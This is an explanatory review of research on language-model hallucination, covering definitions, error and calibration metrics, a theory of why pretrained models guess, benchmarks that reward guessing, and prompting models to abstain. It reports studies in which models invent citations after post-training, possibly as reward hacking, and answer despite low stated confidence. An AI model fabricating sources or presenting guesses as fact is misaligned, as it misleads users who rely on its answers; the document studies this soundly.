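# Can prompting and feedback make language models more trustworthy without new training?

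## What is a hallucination, and what would make a language model trustworthy?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers read equally well whether they are true or false. Some false answers show no sign of doubt, and researchers call these hallucinations. The companies that build the models can reduce such errors through further training, which changes the model itself. Most other people have to use a model as it is, but they can word a request differently, ask the model to check its draft, supply documents, or throw out answers that look doubtful. Those may be the only options for a hospital or a law firm that pays for access to someone else's model.

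### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the user's request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying them by a large store of other numbers, its weights. (Each layer can also add constants called biases, as IBM's *What are LLM parameters?* explains; "weights" often serves as shorthand for both, and a large model can have billions of them.) Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a request x, given weights θ, as a product over its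 tokens:

P_θ(y | x) = P_θ(y₁ | x) × P_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × P_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

No factor in this product measures whether the text is true. On this account, a hallucination is a case in which the weights give a false answer a higher probability than the correct one, such as "Toronto" over "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada. Because tokens are chosen partly at random, the model can also give different answers to the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

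Training sets the weights. In pretraining, a program runs the model over huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Post-training then adjusts the same weights by fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. After that, the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model. Correcting a chatbot therefore leaves its weights unchanged. The correction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next reply, and it stops having any effect once that text is gone.

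A training-time method is anything that changes the weights. One example is abstention training, which changes them so that the model decides for itself when to abstain, that is, to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An inference-time method is anything that people or software do while a finished model is in use and that leaves its weights alone ("inference" is the field's word for running a model). There are several:

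- An instruction in the prompt can invite the model to abstain, and may name a stated threshold, a probability of being right below which the model should do so.
- In self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own answer without new information.
- A consistency check draws two or more answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a warning.
- External feedback brings in information from outside the model, such as search results, tool output, another model or a person.
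- Selective answering withholds a finished answer when its score from a confidence estimator, a procedure that rates how likely each answer is to be right, falls below a threshold set outside the model.
- Changes to decoding or steering alter how the software picks tokens, or shift the model's internal signals, while it runs.

Retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone who cannot retrain a model can still give it a search engine. Anh-Hoang and colleagues nevertheless group retrieval with the remedies for the model's own limitations.

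### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it in nearly the same words. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

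The words "presents as fact" are open to dispute. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving it for confident errors and treats an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the user can consider. The narrower usage seems better for judging trustworthiness, since a wrong guess does less damage when the model labels it as a guess instead of presenting it as fact.

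A second ambiguity, which is older and causes more confusion, is whether output is judged against a source text or against the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. The usual meaning later shifted towards falsehood about the world. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on open questions might call it correct.

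Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit. Whoever runs a test first chooses a reference world (a document, a database or the facts at large) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Under these choices, each claim in the answer is true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but an unknown claim does not automatically count as one.

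Surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), often use the words "factuality" and "faithfulness" for the same distinction. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the FDA rejected it. The summary is false and also contradicts its source, but the two failures can occur separately. A summary may add a true fact that its source lacks, and a chatbot with a search tool may accurately repeat a mistake from a web page. It is clearest to use "hallucination" only for statements that are false about the world and to call statements that the source does not support "unsupported claims". The alternative terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are more likely to confuse readers, because some papers use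 "extrinsic" to mean "not verifiable from the source" and others use it to mean "contrary to external reality".

### Counting errors

Researchers usually measure hallucination by asking a model short questions with known answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions built at OpenAI. Each question has a single indisputable answer and was chosen because at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. TriviaQA, from 2017, collects questions written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents that help to answer them. Natural Questions, from 2019, pairs real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. PopQA turns entries in the database Wikidata into about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to obscure. Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions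 too easy for the models of 2024, so good results on them are weak evidence of accuracy on rare facts, where hallucination is worst.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35. Both models state every answer as fact, so each wrong answer is a hallucination.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
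|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers, out of all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Abstention: questions declined, out of all questions | 0% | 35% |
| Coverage: questions answered, out of all questions | 100% | 65% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Risk: wrong answers, out of questions answered | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% |

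A "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows what the errors were divided by. Each of the last three rows could be called one. B's 10 errors are 10% of all 100 questions, 15% of the 65 it answered and 22% of the 45 it did not get right. A company that replaced A with B could report cutting hallucinations by 75%, 62% or 78%, depending on which rate it used.

Published figures differ in this way. OpenAI reports errors as a share of all SimpleQA questions. By that measure, the error rate is 75% for its older model o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of questions, and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52%. As a share of answers given, the error rates are 76% and 54%. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they are 99% and 33%. Accuracy alone would rank the older model higher, because it answered 24% of all questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%.

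The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last of these denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions and defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. This rate is useful for finding out what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is easy to misread. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and explained the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures cannot both be shares of one total, since they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. The Decoder reported the same 88%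 and rightly interpreted a high rate as a sign of overconfidence, not of ignorance.

Current models can still have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. On the revised set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score (right minus wrong, per hundred questions) of 67. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. To get a low rate on this definition, a model has to abstain on most of the questions it does not get right.

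Whether B is better than A depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses p points, A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 55 − 10p. B scores higher when p is greater than one sixth. Most people asking about a drug dose would set p higher than that.

Two further measures concern the confidence attached to each answer. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If A attaches 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of its 100 answers are right, but the confidence doesn't help identify which 60. Yona and colleagues use this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination.

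Now suppose A gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 30%, of which 15 are right. Accuracy and calibration are unchanged, but the scores now help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Withholding the low-confidence group leaves 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which reduces risk from 40% to 10% but also withholds 15 correct answers.

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 60% gets 0.5, which is no better than chance. The two-group version gets 0.81, and perfect separation would get 1. A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. If it gave 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, it would separate them perfectly but badly understate how reliable its right answers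 are.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on. A more assured tone may raise trust without improving any answers, and users may still distrust a more accurate model. How closely trust and trustworthiness go together in practice is an empirical question. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means that the user accepts the system's right answers and rejects or checks its wrong ones. With the constant 60%, a user of model A has to check all 100 answers to find the 40 errors. The two-group version makes appropriate reliance easier because, although the model still makes 40 errors, the user can find 35 of them by checking 50 answers.

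A trustworthy system, then, needs few errors, signals that show which answers are doubtful, and behaviour that holds across settings.

The acceptable number of errors depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Errors also have to be few relative to the number of questions the model answers, because a model that abstains on everything makes none. Jackson and colleagues concede that such a model would have scored 0 on their index and placed fourth among the 36 they tested.

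Signals of doubt have to differ from answer to answer. A warning under every reply that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same flaw as the constant 60%. Yona and colleagues compare a good system to a doctor, whom patients trust to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis even though the doctor doesn't know everything. They also acknowledge that a model is confident in some of its errors. Even an honest report of its uncertainty would give no warning of these, and they see no remedy except more knowledge. A model with good signals therefore still needs a low error rate.

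The most developed account of behaviour across settings concerns agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means limits on how much harm a failure does. They measure each separately from accuracy. To measure consistency, they run a task several times, take the success rate p̂ and compute (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. To measure one kind of robustness, they reword the instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and divide the new accuracy by the old. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found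 that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asks a model five factual questions one at a time, then all five in a single long request, and compares the answers. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also gets its facts right in a long reply. A low error rate on SimpleQA is therefore evidence only about short questions with one answer, and a user who wants a ten-page briefing needs evidence about long answers.

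## Why do models guess, and which causes can be reached without training?

A model can hallucinate even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues proved this in 2026 for models that have only been pretrained. The proof compares generating a valid text with classifying a finished text as valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text, and software can label a text valid whenever that probability is above a cut-off. Roughly speaking, a pretrained model that classifies badly in this way must also generate errors.

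### From classifying to generating

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors no probability, and the model learns an approximation of it, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. In the classification test, half of the items come from p and the other half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that it mislabels is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then reads:

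err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, the error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate, less two corrections.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each leads to the factor of 2. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but an accepted one has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. Second, the classifier may reject valid texts because the model gives them very low probabilities. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also produce low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Hardly any of these can be valid, since each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, so they make up about 30% of the model's output, twice the 15% of the test that was misclassified.

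The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap |p̂(T) − p(T)| between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to T, the set of texts that the classifier accepts. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the model gave T too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve the model's predictions, and training keeps making such improvements. δ differs from the calibration of stated confidence because it concerns only the probabilities of texts at a single cut-off.

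Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people missing from its training text, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Every statement then has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the cut-off of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects them all. That is correct for the errors but wrong for the valid statements, so err_iiv is 50%. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the true rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

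The theorem is consistent with a model that makes no errors because it always replies "I don't know". Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is only a small part of ordinary text, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that has a table of answers and a calculator, abstains on everything else, and so would never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models fresh from pretraining. The proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time, so a different architecture that fitted the training text equally well would face the same bound.

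### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn. Birthdays follow none. Theorem 3 covers this case in a simplified setting, in which each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of every other answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

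err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should therefore be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

The expected errors are on facts that the model has never seen, not on those it has seen only once. The proof uses an estimator from Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings this year were of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many others are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses about the rest. Its error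 rate is also about sr.

The word "roughly" matters for small training sets. For birthdays, the second term lowers the floor by half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term lowers it by another half point, to about 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples, the third term lowers it by 12 points instead, to below 8%.

The bound extends a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. As restated in *Innovation* (2026), the theorem is that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on very simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the item before. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase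 that the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

Researchers also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in fine-tuning cut hallucination by about 40%. Late repetition made GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition cut their hallucination rate by 8–10%. These experiments support the theory in small models, but someone using a finished model cannot change its training data.

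The singleton rate does not account for every error. It is close to zero for country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It should also be low for books and articles, since web pages and reference lists mention them repeatedly, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word and found one D. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text, or fail on questions unlike anything in it.

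### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucination, since it can teach a model to abstain. They argue that hallucination persists because developers choose models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing.

Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention earns nothing, while a guess with probability q of being right earns an average of q points. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so abstaining is never the best policy. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess earns an average of q − (1 − q)L points, which is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). The break-even probability is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

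In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which cover science, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

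The survey covers headline leaderboards, not every test. One of the four belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know" as correct. Outside the four, Artificial Analysis's net score also penalizes guessing. Still, ranking systems by accuracy can penalize a safer one. In an experiment in the same paper, four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. For xAI's Grok 4, this cut errors from about 47% of questions to 15%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%.

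None of this proves that rewards for guessing cause the hallucinations in released models. The most direct test so far is in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models saved at successive stages of training. Fabrication of references rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

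However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven", since the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling this would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, so its rates may not hold for the largest current models, and it used only one human annotator. Whatever the cause, the effect matters to users because the wording of a prompt changed how often the models invented sources, without any change to their weights.

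### Sorting the causes by what can reach them

Someone who cannot retrain a model needs to know which of these causes a prompt, a search engine or a filter could affect. The table draws on several lines of research and is not an established classification. *HACK* (2025) uses a similar scheme, which sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What may help while the model is in use |
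|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The weights do not contain the answer | Outside evidence; abstaining avoids the error but supplies no answer |
| Unreported ignorance | The model's internal signals indicate doubt, but it answers anyway | Instructions to abstain, or a filter on doubtful answers |
| Poor recall | The weights contain the fact, but the question does not bring it out | More reasoning, or several attempts |
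| Consistent error (loosely, a false belief) | The weights favour the same wrong answer each time | Outside evidence; checks from inside the model are weak |

The causes can overlap. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, it probably lacked the fact, and it also failed to abstain. A search engine might have supplied the date, and comparing the three answers would have exposed the guessing. But search cannot remove the incentive to guess. If it finds nothing, a model tuned for accuracy still does better by answering than by abstaining. The table doesn't cover some errors, such as answering about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. In that case, the model needed to ask which the user meant.

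**Missing facts and poor recall.** In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that models hadn't stored from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to supply the missing words. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

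Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those they had not stored. This difference is good evidence that poor recall is a cause of guessing separate from missing knowledge, and that extra computation can reduce it.

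Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

These figures probably understate how often facts are missing in ordinary use. Developers train models heavily on Wikipedia, but a patient's records or last week's court ruling may not be in the weights. The recall test was also strict, since a model counted as knowing a fact only if it passed all four questions. The results are therefore compatible with the once-seen-fact bound, which matters most for details that appear only in an obituary or a set of meeting notes.

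More reasoning has also increased hallucination and made models worse at abstaining in studies cited by Yona and colleagues. They suggest that pressure to be useful may lead a model to complete a line of reasoning that justifies a wrong answer. Reasoning seems most useful when the fact is available to the model, but the user usually cannot know this in advance.

**Unreported ignorance.** Direct evidence shows that models carry some information about what they cannot answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced the first token of a reply. They calculated a margin, the highest score of any token that would begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the model did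 next in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. The researchers traced the decision to a subset of each network's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly.

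Amplifying the later components a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged. A small separate program that read the circuit's signals did better, raising the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. This method left the model's weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internal signals, which companies that sell models as a service generally do not give. The test also does not fully represent everyday hallucination, because its unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the answer. A model may recognise such questions more easily than an ordinary question whose answer it does not have.

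**Consistent errors.** Internal signals are much less useful when a wrong answer comes from a strong association. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model answer correctly when asked where he worked but can also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated such errors from guesses in two small open models. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers.

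In LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods found unassociated errors well, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. For errors driven by an association, the AUROC was 0.48–0.69, which at the low end is no better than chance. The model's internal states mostly reflected whether it was drawing on something it had learned about the subject, which it does in both true and false answers. Even after fine-tuning to refuse, the model declined only 33% of the questions that had led to associated errors, compared with 82% of those that had led to unassociated ones. The experiment did not test whether associated errors recur every time someone asks, so their link to consistent errors is likely but inferred.

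The two kinds of error may also explain why confidence scores tend to be useful but imperfect. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC for realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. When a test mixes two kinds of error, its AUROC is the average of their separate values, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in LLaMA-3-8B, and weighting the midpoints of the two ranges accordingly gives a rough estimate of 0.85. For the most popular subjects, their share was 29%, which lowers the estimate to about 0.80. Detection may therefore be weaker on the well-known people and places users are most likely to ask about, even though the model makes fewer errors there.

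## Does it help to tell a model to admit when it does not know?

Telling a model in the prompt to admit when it does not know is the easiest remedy for guessing when its internal signals indicate doubt. This instruction often changes how many questions the model declines to answer. It is harder to establish whether the model declines the questions it would have gotten wrong. A model that skipped half its questions at random would make half as many errors, but it would also give half as many right answers, so its risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) would stay the same.

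### Permission to say "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain about questions from PopQA. Whenever a model abstained, they asked the question again and made it give its best guess. These guesses show how many wrong answers and how many right answers the instruction prevented.

| Model | Coverage without / with the instruction | Risk without / with the instruction | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
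|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% / 29% | 53% / 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% / 70% | 44% / 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% / 0.2% | 68% / 12% | 100% | 99% |

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, ended with the lowest risk but is useless, because it answered only about two questions in a thousand. GPT-5 mini withheld most of its errors, but also more than half of its right answers. Subtracting the share of right answers withheld (the last column) from the share of errors withheld (the column before it) gives a score for judgement. The score is 1 if the model withholds every error and no right answer, and 0 if it withholds both at the same rate. The three models score 0.35, 0.31 and 0.01.

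An instruction can also suppress useful abstention. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the SimpleQA questions with no guidance on abstaining, it declined 63% of them. When they told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16% to 22% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so without guidance the model had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

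GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was much worse at judging when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, then added a fifth option for abstaining and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, yet the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 36% to 31%. Per hundred questions, it avoided about 23 wrong answers and gave up about 34 right ones. The researchers also told the model, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, which may explain some of the lost right answers.

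GPT-4o could have judged better when to abstain, because the probabilities it gave to the four options separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. But its abstentions followed those probabilities only loosely. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and its abstention rate changed gradually on either side of that point.

In Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the researchers altered the internal signals directly. Pushing them towards the pattern typical of low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, while pushing them towards high confidence cut that to 7%. Confidence therefore helps determine whether a model abstains. Someone writing a prompt also needs to know whether its wording can set the confidence level at which the model abstains.

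### Putting a price on errors

A stated confidence threshold is more precise than "when uncertain", and the right threshold depends on the penalty for an error. As the previous section showed, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when q, the chance of being right, is above t = L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3. Rearranging gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 99% is appropriate when a wrong answer loses 99 times as many points as a right answer earns.

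Kalai and colleagues presented the same rule to the models as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the best policy is the same under both versions. At a threshold of 75%, the added text begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then gives the score for abstaining.

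The average score per question under penalty L can also be written as

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t)

A model that always abstains scores 0. A negative score means that accuracy on the answered questions was below t, that is, risk was above 25% at L = 3 or above 10% at L = 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Every model also scored better when told about a penalty of 1 than when the same penalty was applied without being mentioned. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes the scores at the two higher penalties.

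| Model | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below one that always abstains. The best score at L = 9 was −1.01, which means that model answered at least 11% of all questions wrong, since each wrong answer loses 9 points. SimpleQA is hard by design, but that doesn't justify the low scores, because the models could decline any question they found hard.

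The models may have scored below zero because they failed to apply the threshold, or because they applied it to inflated estimates of their own chances of being right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by asking ten models to state their confidence and checking each decision against it. In their test, RiskEval, they told the models the penalty, which was as high as 100 points, and left them to work out the threshold.

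The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for wrong answers grew. Judging by their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, all ten still answered more than half of the questions wrongly at penalties of 10 or more. At these penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, but GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. Its decisions followed the rule only 19% of the time. Inflated confidence cannot explain the mismatch, because the rule was applied to the confidence the model itself stated.

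Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. All ten models scored better when the researchers applied the rule to that confidence themselves afterwards. The prompts may have discouraged abstention, because both versions told the model to provide its "best answer", which sounds like a request for a guess.

Zong and colleagues got a larger effect by rewarding abstention. In their full prompt, I-CALM, they ask the model for a confidence figure and offer 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also list five principles, such as telling the truth. With this scoring, if q is the chance of being right, answering has a higher average score than abstaining when q − (1 − q) is greater than 0.4, which means q is above 70%. They then removed one part of the prompt at a time to see what each contributed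 in GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Risk | Judgement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without the confidence figure | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

Asking for a confidence figure kept the model from abstaining indiscriminately. Without that request, risk was lower, but only because the model withheld so many answers. Zong and colleagues also compared the full prompt with a filter on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers, and report that the prompt improved judgement by 28.7% on average. That average depends heavily on the weakest model, Llama-3-8B, which gained 78%, while Gemini gained 16% and GPT-5 mini lost 8%.

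For all three models, answering scored lower on average than abstaining would have. Risk had to be below 30% for answering to score higher, and it was 36% for GPT-5 mini, 32% for Gemini and 52% for Llama. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have moved GPT-5 mini's threshold for answering from 70% to 99%, but its risk barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 did lower its risk, to 28.5%. But when abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, the model should never answer, and it still gave 68% of the right answers it had. It seems to have responded more to the prominence of the reward than to the expected score.

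### A line of text outweighs the threshold

Moon tested how much the prompt's wording, rather than the numerical threshold, explains such results. To follow a threshold, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A rise in abstention is evidence only that the model meets the first requirement.

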